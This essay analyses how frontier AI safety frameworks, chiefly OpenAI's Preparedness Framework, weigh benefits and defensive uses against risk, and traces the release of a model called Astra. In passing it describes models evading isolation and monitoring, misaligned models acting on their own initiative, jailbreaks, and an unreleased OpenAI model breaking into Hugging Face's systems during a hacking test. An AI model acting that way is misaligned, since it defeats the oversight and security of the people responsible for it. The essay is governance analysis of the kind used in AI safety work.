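# Where benefits and defensive uses enter frontier AI safety frameworks

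## How frontier safety frameworks work and where a benefit can enter

A frontier safety framework is a document in which an AI developer sets out how it will identify, limit and make decisions about severe risks from its most capable models, such as a biological weapon made with a model's help, a cyberattack on a power grid, or an AI system that its developers can no longer control. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta have each published one. Most of the text covers which abilities of a model are dangerous, what protections a model with those abilities needs, and who may approve its release.

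The same models are also useful, sometimes in the field where they are dangerous. A model that finds software flaws helps both attackers and the people trying to fix those flaws first. There are therefore reasons for and against releasing it. A company can state the benefits and weigh them openly, or it can exclude them from the decision. It can also leave them unmentioned, in which case they may still influence choices that look purely technical. Outsiders can hold a company accountable for how it weighs benefits only if they can see how it does so.

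### Origins and current versions

METR, a research organisation that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, introduced the idea in 2023, and Anthropic published the first version of its policy that September. At the time, Anthropic promised to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level of capability, according to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research institute GovAI. OpenAI (2023) followed with a trial version of its own framework that December, and Google followed in May 2024.

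That same month, sixteen companies, including all four of these developers, signed up to the UK and Republic of Korea governments' *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). They promised to publish frameworks with thresholds at which severe risks, "unless adequately mitigated, would be deemed intolerable". They would develop and deploy a model further only if the residual risk, the risk left after safeguards, stayed below the threshold. In extreme cases, they would not develop or deploy it at all.

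Benefits hardly figure in that rule. Elsewhere, the signatories affirm that they will build AI to help with the world's greatest challenges, and they may withhold information if publishing it would do harm out of proportion to the societal benefit. Neither passage allows a company to exceed the risk threshold because of a benefit. But the companies define the thresholds themselves, with input from governments "as appropriate", and the commitments don't prevent them from considering benefits when they do so.

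By December 2025 twelve companies had published frameworks, by the count in METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). The four that matter here are these:

| Developer | Document | First version | Latest version |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Preparedness Framework | December 2023 | Version 2, 15 April 2025 |
| Anthropic | Responsible Scaling Policy | September 2023 | Version 3.4, 8 July 2026 |
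| Google DeepMind | Frontier Safety Framework | May 2024 | Version 3.1, 17 April 2026 |
| Meta | Frontier AI Framework | 2025 | A successor document, 2026 |

OpenAI's entry may change. Constantin (2026) reported in August, in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, that OpenAI was working on a new version of its framework. Two weeks later, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* still applied the existing version to the company's newest model. Anthropic (2026) still listed version 3.4 of its framework as current on a page it updated on 2 December.

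### From threat model to decision

Companies use different terms but follow much the same procedure. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) shows it unusually concretely. METR wrote the draft from the point of view of an imaginary developer, drawing mainly on the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, and warns that it is not a recommendation. Its treatment of cyberattacks is the running example here.

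The developer begins with a threat model, a plausible path from something a model can do to a catastrophe. In METR's draft, a model does cheaply what now takes a team of skilled attackers, so destructive attacks multiply and overwhelm existing defences. The developer then sets a capability threshold, the level of ability that would make that path possible. METR's draft sets it at solving, half the time, offensive tasks that would take a median human expert eight hours. Few real thresholds are so easy to measure. OpenAI's threshold for biological weapons, for instance, depends on whether a model gives novices "meaningful counterfactual assistance", and somebody has to judge what is meaningful.

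Evaluations establish whether a model has reached the threshold. The hypothetical developer in METR's draft runs light tests each time effective compute (computing power adjusted for better algorithms) doubles, and a full assessment before the model goes on sale. Testers must try to draw out everything the model can do, because weak testing can miss dangerous capabilities. If the model reaches the threshold, the developer must apply safeguards, including refusals, filters against misuse, monitoring, limits on access, and protection of the model's weights, the numerical parameters that a thief could use to run the model without the filters. Under the draft, the developer must secure the weights against most malicious attackers before it develops such a model, and must verify customers' identities before it gives them the advanced cyber capabilities.

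Somebody then has to judge whether the residual risk is acceptable. The most demanding form of this judgment is a safety case, a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system's risk is acceptable in a given use. Aviation and nuclear power rely on safety cases. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September 2026, describes them as an aspiration and acknowledges how hard it would be to make them as rigorous for AI as they are in those industries.

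Finally, named people make the decision. At Anthropic, for example, the chief executive and a designated Responsible Scaling Officer normally have final approval. METR found that all twelve frameworks of late 2025 include some arrangement for accountability, but only nine set conditions for halting a deployment and only eight set conditions for halting development.

"Acceptable" is the most important term in this procedure and the least defined. A risk can be acceptable because it is small, because it is no larger than the risks society already tolerates, or because it comes with a benefit.

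### Six points of entry

A benefit can enter a framework at six points. The obvious one is the judgment on residual risk. A benefit can also affect which capabilities a developer tracks, where it sets the threshold, how strict it makes the safeguards, who it gives access to, and how it later revises the framework.

**Choosing what to track.** A framework requires no action on a capability it does not track. In METR's comparison, Google's framework covered harmful manipulation, while Meta's covered only cybersecurity and chemical and biological risks. A good tutor also needs the ability to change people's minds, and a company that valued this ability could leave it off its list. Whether any company has done so for this reason is unknown, because an omission does not reveal its motive. A framework may also mention the benefits of a capability it does track. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*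 (2025) describes the discoveries that biological and chemical capabilities make possible before it describes the danger.

**Placing the threshold.** When a threshold is set higher, fewer useful models need burdensome safeguards. Its effective height depends heavily on the baseline used for comparison. OpenAI measures a model's help to would-be makers of biological weapons against the tools available in 2021, and Google measures against a world without generative AI. Meta's 2025 framework asked how far a model would "uniquely enable" an attack, so help already available elsewhere counted for less. This is an argument from marginal risk, the risk a model adds to what other models and existing tools already pose. Such an argument makes no claim about benefits, but it also favours release, and the two kinds of argument tend to appear together. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026)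 links them by requiring the company to analyse the benefits of going ahead if it judges the risk from the whole industry to be high and proceeds partly on marginal-risk grounds.

**Setting the strictness of safeguards.** A filter that blocks questions about pathogens will also block some vaccine researchers. Monitoring takes money and computing power; Constantin put the overhead of OpenAI's new monitoring at about 20% of compute. A developer can therefore loosen a safeguard for the sake of users without changing any threshold. Several texts call for measures in proportion to the risk. Google DeepMind (2025), for example, speaks of addressing risks in proportion to their severity. Taken literally, this principle bases safeguards on harm alone. Benefits enter the decision when a company considers whether a filter is worth the good answers it suppresses.

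**Deciding who gets access.** Under tiered access, a developer gives vetted users capabilities that it withholds from the general public. Anthropic allowed for this in October 2024. It still required intensive red-teaming (organised attempts to defeat the safeguards) for general access, but for sufficiently trusted users it required access controls and monitoring instead. A developer can also restrict a model first and release it more widely later. Digital Journal's *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns* (2026) reported that Google withheld Gemini 4 Argon, then its most powerful model, from the public "for now". Tiered access is the natural place for defensive benefits to enter, since a company can give the capability to the people who will use it for defence. It works only as well as the vetting and the vetted users' own security.

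A benefit can enter explicitly when a developer decides whether to accept the residual risk. Anthropic's current policy requires a risk-benefit determination, which states whether the company believes that benefits justify the risks it has identified and, if so, why. The Seoul commitments contain no such step, and developers following them check only whether the residual risk stays below the threshold.

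**Rewriting the framework.** A company can change every limit in its own framework. The Seoul signatories reserved the right to change their approaches as long as they explained themselves publicly, and they have used that right freely. Anthropic has issued nine versions of its framework, five of them in 2026. Google published four editions in 23 months (Rijo, 2026, *Google raises security to level 2+ for 3 types of dangerous AI*).

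A revision can bring a benefit into a framework that previously excluded it. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) committed the company to keeping risks "below acceptable levels". The 2026 policy describes how the company aims to ensure "that the benefits of our models exceed their costs". Anthropic argues that a careful developer who pauses alone may leave frontier development to careless ones. That may well be right, but the revision changes the standard that any later release has to meet, and someone who studied only the release decisions would miss the change.

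### Two kinds of defensive argument

Companies often justify releasing a model with dangerous cyber abilities by pointing to its defensive uses. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) describes abilities that can both strengthen defences and enable attacks "at unprecedented speed and scale". This argument can rest on two different claims, which need different treatment.

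A developer may claim that releasing a model lowers the risk in question. For example, if attackers and defenders both get the model, and defenders fix more vulnerabilities than attackers exploit, then fewer attacks succeed than if the company had kept the model to itself. Because this claim is about the size of the risk, it belongs in the risk estimate, and a developer can make it even under a framework that gives no weight to benefits.

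The claim may instead be that the model does some other kind of good, such as speeding up drug research or saving programmers time. These benefits don't change the danger of a cyberattack, so the developer has to weigh them against it. That requires deciding how much of one kind of good outweighs a different kind of harm, and whether it is acceptable for the people who benefit to impose a risk on people who don't.

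Measuring harms and benefits in the same unit does not turn the second claim into the first. *Reducing Risks, Protecting People*, which explains how the UK's Health and Safety Executive makes its decisions, gives the example of electricity. Electricity kills some people each year, at an individual risk of about one in a million, and saves many more through light, heat and life-support machines. The harm and the benefit can both be counted in lives, but the lives saved by life-support machines do not make live wires any safer.

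A claim that release lowers the risk is the stronger of the two if it is true, but it depends on several conditions. *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, an OpenAI policy paper of October 2026, describes a "defender's window", a brief period in which AI may give defenders a temporary advantage. If the advantage is temporary, it supports giving defenders the capability first more than it supports releasing it to everyone at once. Defenders also have to fix the flaws they find, and the same paper lists insecure software, weak access controls and underfunded maintenance among the problems that have persisted for decades. A hospital without staff to install updates could end up worse off even if the total number of successful attacks falls. The offset also applies only within the same threat model, so better software security does little to reduce the risk from a pathogen.

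A company could also count the same benefit twice. If it has already lowered its risk estimate because defenders will patch their systems, it should not count the patching again when it weighs benefits against risks.

### Explicit, bounded and checkable

Three tests help compare how the frameworks weigh benefits against risks. The weighing is *explicit* if the framework states that benefits count, which benefits count, and in which decision. A preamble about the promise of AI does not meet this test. The weighing is *bounded* if the framework sets a limit on risk that no benefit can override, or limits how far benefits may relax a rule. It is *checkable* if outsiders could tell from disclosed evidence whether the company did the weighing and whether it was sound.

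A framework can pass one test and fail the others. For example, a promise to release a model whenever benefits exceed costs is fairly explicit but not bounded. A flat ceiling on risk is bounded, even if the framework never mentions benefits.

British safety regulation offers a well-developed example of a limit on the risks that benefits can justify. HSE divides risks into three regions, a scheme that goes back to its work on nuclear power stations. At the bottom, below a yearly risk of death of about one in a million, it usually asks for no further action. In the middle, people tolerate a risk for the sake of a benefit, provided the risk is as low as reasonably practicable. At the top, a risk is unacceptable "whatever the level of benefits". For an individual, the top region starts at about 1 in 1,000 a year for workers and 1 in 10,000 for members of the public. For a single accident that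 kills 50 people or more at a major industrial site, the limit is a frequency of 1 in 5,000 a year. HSE objects that pure cost-benefit rules set no upper limit on risk. Its own limit is not absolute, since it allows for "exceptional reasons" and calls the figures guidelines. The figures also do not transfer directly to AI, since even other industries do not all use precisely the same limits, according to an official account of the nuclear limits on the website of ONR, the UK's nuclear regulator.

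How well a framework can be checked depends on what the company publishes. The Seoul commitments end with the sentence "It should be possible to assess whether thresholds have been breached", but don't specify who should be able to do so. Anthropic's current policy defines a report as "significantly redacted" when readers of the public version could not meaningfully assess whether they agree with its conclusions. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored the published frameworks on a long list of criteria and found a median of only 18%. A composite of the best score any company achieved on each criterion came to only 54%. These scores cover risk management as a whole, so they are only indirect evidence of how companies weigh benefits.

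### A worked example

In an example with invented figures, a company wants to release a model that would add a 0.2% chance per year of a cyber catastrophe costing $1 trillion. The expected cost is 0.002 × $1 trillion, or $2 billion a year. The model would also help defenders prevent ordinary break-ins that would otherwise cost $3 billion a year. The 0.2% estimate does not already account for this saving.

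Under one possible rule, a developer only nets the two figures and releases the model if the result is positive. Another rule first caps the added chance of catastrophe at 0.1% a year, and the developer nets the figures only for a model that stays within the cap.

| Invented case | Added chance per year | Expected cost | Defensive benefit | Netting only | Cap, then netting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
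| First plan | 0.2% | $2.0 billion | $3.0 billion | Release (+$1.0 billion) | No release |
| First plan, benefit halved | 0.2% | $2.0 billion | $1.5 billion | No release (−$0.5 billion) | No release |
| With safeguards | 0.08% | $0.8 billion | $2.0 billion | Release (+$1.2 billion) | Release |

The netting rule allows the first plan, which has a net benefit of $1 billion. The cap blocks it, and would still block it if the benefit were $30 billion. If the company adds safeguards that cut the chance of harm to 0.08% but also hinder some defenders, reducing the benefit to $2 billion, both rules allow the release.

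The netting rule favours the safeguards here by only $0.2 billion. If they had cut the benefit to $1.7 billion, the net gain with them would have been $0.9 billion, and a company that maximised the net figure would have released the model without them, even though the cap would still have required them.

The netting rule is weak because its result depends on the benefit estimate. If the first plan's defensive benefit is really $1.5 billion, half the estimate, the decision changes from release to no release under the netting rule but stays the same under the cap. An error of that size is easy to make about break-ins that never happened, and the estimate comes from the company that wants to release the model.

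One drawback of the cap is that it rejects a plan with a positive expected value. HSE concedes that limits of this kind can lead regulators to base decisions on unrealistic worst cases and to require safety measures at disproportionate cost. The cap also shifts the argument to the estimated chance of harm with safeguards. If the true chance is 0.12% and not 0.08%, the release breaks the cap, though it still passes on netting. HSE can compare its limits with actual death rates, such as 1 in 21,438 a year for construction workers in 1999/2000. Nobody has a comparable record for trillion-dollar losses caused by AI. This is presumably one reason developers base their thresholds on model capabilities, which they can at least test.

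A cap on each release also does not limit the total. Ten releases that each added a separate 0.08% a year would all pass, but together they would add about 0.8% a year, eight times the cap.

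## OpenAI's Preparedness Framework

Under the central standard of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, OpenAI may release a model with dangerous capabilities once its safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. Unlike the earlier example, the framework sets no numerical cap on the chance of a catastrophe and has no step for subtracting expected harm from expected benefit. How far a benefit can influence a release therefore depends on what goes into the judgment that the safeguards are sufficient and on who makes it.

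Version 2 still appears to be the latest edition, although OpenAI announced in August 2026, in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), that it would "evolve" the framework. Axios explained in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) that models were reaching thresholds in a document that mostly dates from 2023. OpenAI still applied the existing thresholds when it released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September (*Safety overview*, 2026). OpenAI had written in version 2 that it expected to update the framework before any model reached Critical, the higher of its two thresholds, but Astra reached Critical before that update.

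### Benefits on the first page

OpenAI tracks three kinds of capability and introduces each partly by its benefits. Biological and chemical capabilities can make it easier to build weapons "in addition to unlocking discoveries and cures". Cybersecurity capabilities help protect vulnerable systems but also make large-scale attacks possible. AI self-improvement, a model's ability to speed up AI research, brings helpful capabilities sooner but may make AI harder for people to control. The earlier *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) introduced its categories only by their dangers. When OpenAI announced version 2 in *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), it added that it expected some of AI's most transformative benefits to come from science, engineering and research, including from the capabilities it was tracking.

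Removing the benefit phrases from the first page would not change the framework's thresholds, the safeguards each threshold requires, or who makes the decisions. The framework also defines severe harm as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or economic losses in the hundreds of billions of dollars, without subtracting lives saved or money earned elsewhere.

Benefits also appear indirectly in later parts of the framework. The table of thresholds defines the biological and chemical category as the ability to speed up research and widen access to it, which also describes a useful tool. For self-improvement, the benefit and the danger are measured in almost the same way. A model reaches the High threshold when its impact, compared with 2024, equals giving every OpenAI researcher a very good mid-career engineer as an assistant, and OpenAI would presumably want such a model. A company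 that wants to keep such capabilities will look for safeguards that leave them intact. OpenAI notes in its change log that reducing risk "generally does not require reducing capability", although it also lists filtering dangerous knowledge out of the training data as an option.

The framework comes closest to making benefits a rule in its column of required safeguards. Once a model reaches the High cyber threshold, OpenAI is to contribute to better policies and tools for cyberdefence, and at the Critical biological threshold it is to contribute to pandemic preparedness. These duties are in addition to the other safeguards, so OpenAI cannot skip a misuse filter because it has helped defenders. The framework does not specify how much help is enough.

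### What OpenAI tracks

OpenAI makes a capability a Tracked Category, which it tests regularly and prepares safeguards for in advance, if the risk the capability creates meets five criteria. The risk must be *plausible*, with an identifiable causal path from the capability to severe harm, and *measurable*, so that tests can track the potential for that harm. The harm must be *severe* by OpenAI's definition in at least one threat model. The outcome must be *net new*, and it must be *instantaneous or irremediable*, meaning that people feel the harm at once or no feasible measure could prevent it from following.

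An outcome is net new if nobody could cause it with existing tools and without frontier AI. The comparison includes the outcome's scale, who causes it and what it costs, so the criterion is broader than its name suggests. For example, a single hospital break-in would not be net new, because a criminal gang could have carried one out in 2021. But if a model let one person break into a thousand hospitals for the price of a subscription, that outcome would be net new.

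OpenAI gives 2021 as an example of a baseline date for judging existing tools. Because that date precedes the current generation of AI, one company's releases don't become part of the next company's baseline. If the baseline were whatever is on the market today, a danger would stop counting as new once enough models posed it. The baseline also doesn't take benefits into account, so valuable uses, including new defensive ones, don't remove a capability from the list.

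Version 2 removed the persuasion category, a change that Goldman and Kahn (2025) put in the headline of *OpenAI updated its safety framework*. In the beta, the High threshold was the persuasive power of a "country-wide change agent", and the Critical threshold was the power to make almost anyone act against their natural interest. OpenAI says that persuasion risks do not fit its criteria and that many of them need society-wide solutions. It points to its ban on using its products for political campaigning and lobbying, and to its investigations of influence operations.

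OpenAI does not explain which criterion persuasion fails. It is most likely "instantaneous or irremediable", since opinions usually shift slowly and the public can respond. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz objected, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, that society might cope with moderately persuasive models but not with one at the old Critical level. That seems right, and the substitutes OpenAI lists don't meet the objection. A usage policy governs what customers do with a model after release, while a tracked category requires tests before release and, at the highest risk level, a halt to development.

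Coggins, Saeri and colleagues (2025), in *The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation*, criticize the criteria more generally. They compared the framework with a repository of AI risks compiled at MIT and found that it gives low priority to evaluating 21 of 24 kinds of risk. This count makes the gap look larger than it is, because the repository includes risks such as unfair discrimination, which OpenAI tests for outside this framework. Their stronger point is that a capability can cause severe harm without being measurable, net new or instantaneous. Difficulty in measuring a risk is a reason to research it and does not make the risk smaller. OpenAI, for example, moved nuclear and radiological weapons from its main list to a second list of Research Categories, partly because nobody can fully study nuclear weapons development outside a classified setting.

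### The cyber thresholds and the balance of attack and defence

Cybersecurity is the area where a benefit can most easily be a reduction in the tracked risk itself. OpenAI reworded both cybersecurity thresholds in 2025. In the table below, an exploit is a working attack on a software flaw, and a zero-day is a flaw the software's maker does not yet know about.

| Threshold | 2023 beta | Version 2 |
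|---|---|---|
| High | The model, equipped with tools, develops proofs of concept for high-value exploits against hardened targets on its own, or carries out a whole operation from a detailed strategy | The model removes bottlenecks that limit how many attacks people can carry out, for example by running whole operations on reasonably hardened targets automatically, or by automatically finding and exploiting flaws that are useful in real attacks |
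| Critical | The model finds zero-days and builds working exploits of every severity in all software projects on its own, or plans and executes novel attacks on hardened targets from a high-level goal | The same, but in "many hardened real-world critical systems" instead of all software projects |

The Critical threshold became easier to reach, since hardly any attacker could exploit all software. The direction of the High threshold's change is less clear. Targets now need only be reasonably hardened, but the framework dropped the version in which a person supplies the strategy. In *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, the commentator Stein-Perlman was moderately worried about the new thresholds, especially for cyber. Only the cyber entry in the table requires safeguards against a misaligned model, one that causes harm on its own initiative, so setting the cyber threshold too high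 would also delay those safeguards.

According to the High entry, the risk is that a model "may upset the current cyberoffense-cyberdefense balance" by automating and multiplying existing attacks. Defenders' gains could in principle offset attackers' gains. As an invented example, suppose attackers make 1,000 serious attempts a year and 100 succeed. A new model doubles the attempts to 2,000, but defenders use it to fix so many flaws that only 5% succeed. Attackers still succeed 100 times, so the balance has arguably held.

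A model reaches the High threshold once it removes attackers' bottlenecks, no matter how much patching defenders do. This is sensible because OpenAI can test a model's abilities before release, whereas patching happens afterwards, if at all.

OpenAI could still count the offset later, when it estimates the risk of deploying a High model, because that estimate refers back to the same threat model. Version 2 neither provides for this nor rules it out. The offset would not cover the other danger in the High entry, that a model able to act alone over long periods might get past OpenAI's own isolation and monitoring.

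### "Sufficiently minimize"

A model at the High threshold must have safeguards that sufficiently minimize the associated risk before OpenAI deploys it. At the Critical threshold, this standard also applies during development. In 2025, OpenAI had not yet specified safeguards for the Critical threshold, and the framework's table required it to halt further development until it had.

OpenAI reaches the judgment in steps. It lists the plausible ways in which severe harm could come about in the planned deployment and matches each with safeguards. For every safeguard it chooses a way of measuring performance and a level the safeguard has to reach. Against malicious users it can argue that they cannot get the capability out of the model, that monitoring would stop them in time, or that nobody with access would misuse it. The results go into a Safeguards Report, along with an assessment of the residual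 risk and any notable limitations of the information. The Safety Advisory Group, an internal group of OpenAI leaders from across the company, then determines whether the safeguards are enough. Version 2 lists what it bases this on:

- the model's level of capability in the tracked category;
- the severe harms described in the threat model, with expert advice where needed;
- the safeguards in place and how effective they are;
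- the baseline risk from other companies' deployed models that have crossed the same thresholds.

The list includes no benefits, and none of the group's options allows for them either. The group can recommend deployment because it is confident in the safeguards, ask for further evaluation, or find the safeguards insufficient and propose changes. It cannot find them insufficient and still recommend release on the grounds that the model's benefits justify it.

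However, the framework doesn't specify how low a risk must be. Minimizing a risk means reducing it as far as possible, but "sufficiently" lets OpenAI stop earlier. The British standard "as low as reasonably practicable" at least makes clear that the risk is weighed against the cost and trouble of the next precaution. Under OpenAI's appendix on safeguards, the company can meet its standard by showing that all plausible known paths to severe harm are "sufficiently addressed", which is circular. The appendix suggests measurements, such as how much effort red-teamers need to get past a refusal or how fast OpenAI fixes a known jailbreak (a way of talking a model out of its restrictions), but it doesn't set the results needed to pass.

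Stein-Perlman considered version 2 better organised than the beta and welcomed its attention to misaligned models inside the company. But he concluded that the framework "isn't much of a commitment" because its sections on safeguards generally do not specify a level of assurance. OpenAI had presented the new version as setting stronger requirements. The Safeguards Report does require more detailed evidence than the beta did, but it does not specify how good that evidence has to be.

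Because the standard is undefined, benefits can influence the group's judgment without anyone mentioning them. If two members disagree over whether a jailbreak that works one time in fifty is rare enough, the one who values the model's uses more will probably accept it sooner. The framework also slightly encourages this by requiring the group's recommendations to be "as targeted and non-disruptive as possible while still mitigating risks of severe harm". In the beta, the same sentence ended with a firmer condition, "while not compromising safety". Neither edition specifies whose disruption counts, so blocking a security researcher and delaying a product launch both qualify.

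The appendix is equally one-sided about trusted users, considering only whether they are safe. For "trust-based access," OpenAI has to establish that those who get the model will not use it in a way that presents a risk of severe harm. It can support this claim with identity checks, existing customer relationships, special usage policies, rate limits, or a gradual widening of access under careful monitoring. A hospital's security team and an advertising agency with equally clean records would qualify equally, even though only the security team would use the model to fix vulnerabilities. Defenders benefit from this arrangement, but they qualify because they are harmless, and the framework gives no weight to their usefulness.

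### The fixed rule of 2023

The beta framework required OpenAI to score each model as low, medium, high or critical in every category, both with and without safeguards. OpenAI could deploy a model only if its score with safeguards was medium or below, and could develop it further only if that score was high or below. In cybersecurity, OpenAI could deploy a model that made skilled attackers about twice as productive at key tasks, but it could deploy one that built high-value exploits on its own only if safeguards lowered its score to medium or below.

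Under such a rule, benefits cannot justify releasing a model whose risk score is too high, even if many hospitals would use it to patch their systems. Defenders could still get access under the beta, since OpenAI noted that restricting a model to trusted parties could count as an effective mitigation. The limit was also less strict than it appeared, because OpenAI called its risk levels speculative and its leadership made the final decision, as it still does.

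OpenAI dropped the scores for a technical reason. Scoring a model with its safeguards meant rerunning the capability tests with those safeguards in place, an approach OpenAI calls flawed in version 2. The criticism is reasonable because a model that declines to answer during a test gets a low score, even though a jailbreak the testers missed would restore the full capability. Examining each safeguard separately is better engineering. But OpenAI also dropped its ceiling on the remaining risk, which it could have kept while changing the measurement.

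The same revision weakened outside checks. The beta provided for qualified, independent third parties to audit the evaluations, as often as the advisory group specified or when the leadership or the board requested it. Under version 2, OpenAI works with outside evaluators if it decides that a deployment warrants deeper testing, and "when available and feasible".

### Who can overrule the group

The Safety Advisory Group only makes recommendations. OpenAI's leadership, meaning the chief executive or a person they designate, makes all final decisions, "including accepting any residual risks". Leadership also appoints the group's members and chair and can decide without the group's participation. The board's Safety and Security Committee oversees these decisions and can require reports, and the board may reverse the decisions.

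The chief executive's decision is where a benefit can most easily enter unseen. Version 2 lists factors for the advisory group to consider but none for the chief executive, who takes the group's recommendation into account and may consider anything else, including defenders' needs, waiting customers, or a competitor's launch date. It is also unclear whether the chief executive could accept a risk that the group found insufficiently minimized. OpenAI says it does not deploy a High model until the risk is sufficiently minimized, yet it also lets the leadership reject the group's recommendations. The two provisions are compatible if the leadership's own view of what is sufficient prevails, but then the rule does little to constrain the person who applies it.

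OpenAI provides some protection by promising to publish, for major deployments, its reasoning and any other decisive context about the model's development or capabilities. A benefit that changed the decision should therefore be included. However, OpenAI may redact or summarise what it discloses about results and safeguards, and readers would not know if it had left out a reason.

Coggins and colleagues treat the chief executive's freedom as one of the framework's main defects. They sorted its provisions by whether they request, demand, encourage, allow or refuse an action, and concluded that it guarantees no mitigation. Part of their case would apply to any company's policy, since they argue that the framework cannot demand anything because it is materially just a PDF file. They read the override correctly, but it is not new, as the beta contained the same sentence about deciding without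 the group. They also write that the chief executive, Sam Altman, co-leads the board's committee, citing the 2024 announcement that created it, but Altman left the committee in September of that year.

According to Constantin's *OpenAI preparedness team* (2026), the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team in July 2026, and OpenAI replied that the team, which does the testing, still exists. The beta framework assigned the team specific duties, including a monthly report to the advisory group, the leadership and the board. Version 2 does not mention the team, so OpenAI could have dissolved it without breaking the framework.

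### When a rival is less careful

In one situation, OpenAI reserves the right to lower its safeguards openly. Another developer might develop or release a High or Critical system without comparable protections. The danger in the world would then be greater already, and OpenAI's own precautions could remove less of it. This is an argument from marginal risk. If OpenAI can "rigorously confirm" that such a thing has happened, it may adjust the safeguards it requires in that capability area, on these conditions:

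- it assesses that the change does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm;
- it publicly acknowledges the change;
- it keeps its safeguards more protective than the other developer's and shares information to validate this.

A model's benefits do not affect whether the clause applies. That depends on whether a rival is careless, so the clause would not apply even to a model that could cure cancer if every rival were careful.

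Coggins and colleagues regard the clause as support for the view that developers will race to the bottom unless someone regulates them. OpenAI anticipated the objection and says it would stay more protective than the rival to avoid such a race. That works between two companies that both follow the rule, because neither may have weaker safeguards than the other. It works less well when a third company follows no rule, since the others may then lower their safeguards to just above its level. The condition on overall risk also weakens as the world gets more dangerous. To use invented figures, an extra 0.05 percentage points looks small if other companies' models already create a 1% yearly chance of catastrophe, but it doubles the risk if they create a 0.05% chance.

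OpenAI could also justify weaker safeguards without meeting the clause's conditions. In every case, the Safety Advisory Group considers the baseline risk from other companies' models as one factor, and doing so does not require OpenAI to announce anything or keep its safeguards stronger than a rival's. The group could therefore find weaker safeguards sufficient because a similar model was already on the market, which is the same argument the clause uses. OpenAI may intend the clause to govern all such cases, but version 2 does not connect the two passages.

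Even so, the clause sets out the most disciplined weighing in the framework, and much of it could be adapted to benefits. Suppose OpenAI wanted to loosen a cyber filter because it hinders defenders. Under a similar clause for benefits, OpenAI would have to confirm the benefit rigorously, establish that the overall risk of severe harm does not meaningfully rise, announce the change and share its evidence. The duty to announce would apply unchanged, and it would be valuable because outsiders can rarely see that a company has loosened a filter, let alone why.

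The benefit would be harder to confirm than a rival's release, which is public, because a prevented break-in usually leaves nothing to count. OpenAI would need a substitute measure, such as the number of serious software flaws that vetted users found with the model and the software's makers then fixed.

The condition on overall risk would treat benefits differently depending on whether they offset the added risk. If extra patching offsets the extra attacks, overall risk has not risen, and OpenAI may loosen the filter. A benefit such as faster drug research could only decide between options that are about equally dangerous. Some would find that too strict, because even a very large benefit could not justify a small but meaningful increase in risk. But it would limit how far benefits can justify risk, and the framework currently has no such limit. The condition that compares OpenAI's safeguards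 with a rival's has no equivalent here, so a fixed minimum would have to replace it, much like the ceiling that OpenAI abandoned in 2025. To make the result convincing to outsiders, somebody other than OpenAI would also have to judge what counts as a meaningful increase.

### The announced revision

In August 2026 OpenAI acknowledged that it needed a broader approach than the current framework. It did so because early tests had suggested that Astra might be Critical in cybersecurity, and because another unreleased OpenAI model had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI wants the revised framework to bring together its monitoring, alignment and security measures across training and deployment. This answers some of the criticism of version 2, since Stein-Perlman had found its proposed safeguards against misaligned models inadequate.

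The announcement contains no plan to define "sufficiently" or to state whether benefits count. Elsewhere, in *Path to Astra*, OpenAI calls helping defenders find and fix vulnerabilities "a central pillar of our safety approach". Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported that the company admitted its limits on the model would also block some legitimate defensive work. OpenAI was already weighing defenders' needs against the risk of misuse, although its framework had no rule for doing so.

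## OpenAI's handling of the Astra model under its Critical cyber threshold

OpenAI released Astra four weeks after it began to suspect that the model had Critical cyber capabilities. In that time it paused part of the model's development, added safeguards and judged them sufficient. It also told the public several times that models like Astra help defenders. In the documents OpenAI published, that argument affected which users got which features, but it had no visible role in Astra's classification or in the finding that the safeguards were sufficient.

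### From suspicion to release

On 7 August 2026 OpenAI announced that it could not rule out Critical capabilities in Astra, which was still in development. It had reached this conclusion the night before, after a few days of internal tests and expert assessments. OpenAI paused internal work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security controls. It also began to monitor every use of Astra as an agent, including in training and testing.

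OpenAI was already dealing with the Hugging Face breach, which had happened while OpenAI models were taking a hacking test called ExploitGym. Fortune (2026) reported that Astra's predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, took part, along with an unreleased model that OpenAI has since deactivated. Astra was not involved.

On 18 August OpenAI described a larger slowdown. For two weeks it had stopped reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model practises tasks and earns rewards for success, on its latest models meant for deployment. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) quotes Sam Altman as writing that OpenAI had always promised to act if capabilities were "outstripping the pace of safety and alignment". The article contrasts OpenAI's slowdown with the position of Anthropic, traditionally the more cautious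 company in public, which had just said it would not have to pause its most capable models if it followed the safeguards in its 186-page report.

OpenAI wrote on 1 September that its two-week pause followed the breach and served to harden its training systems, so the pause was not a response to the Critical threshold. Its August post, however, had given both the breach and the Astra findings as reasons for slowing down. Neither post gives a start date for the pause. In response to the threshold, OpenAI took narrower measures, pausing Astra work that lacked the new controls and monitoring Astra whenever it used tools.

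| Activity | What OpenAI did | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning on models meant for deployment, including some of Astra's | Paused it for two weeks after the breach | Continued at smaller scale under stricter controls |
| Largest planned run, apparently for future versions of Astra | Held it back for longer | Restarted it on 28 August |
| Astra work that did not meet the new security controls | Paused it from 7 August | Still had "a significant number" of workloads paused on 18 August |
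| Astra training and tests that met the controls | Let them continue | Let them continue |
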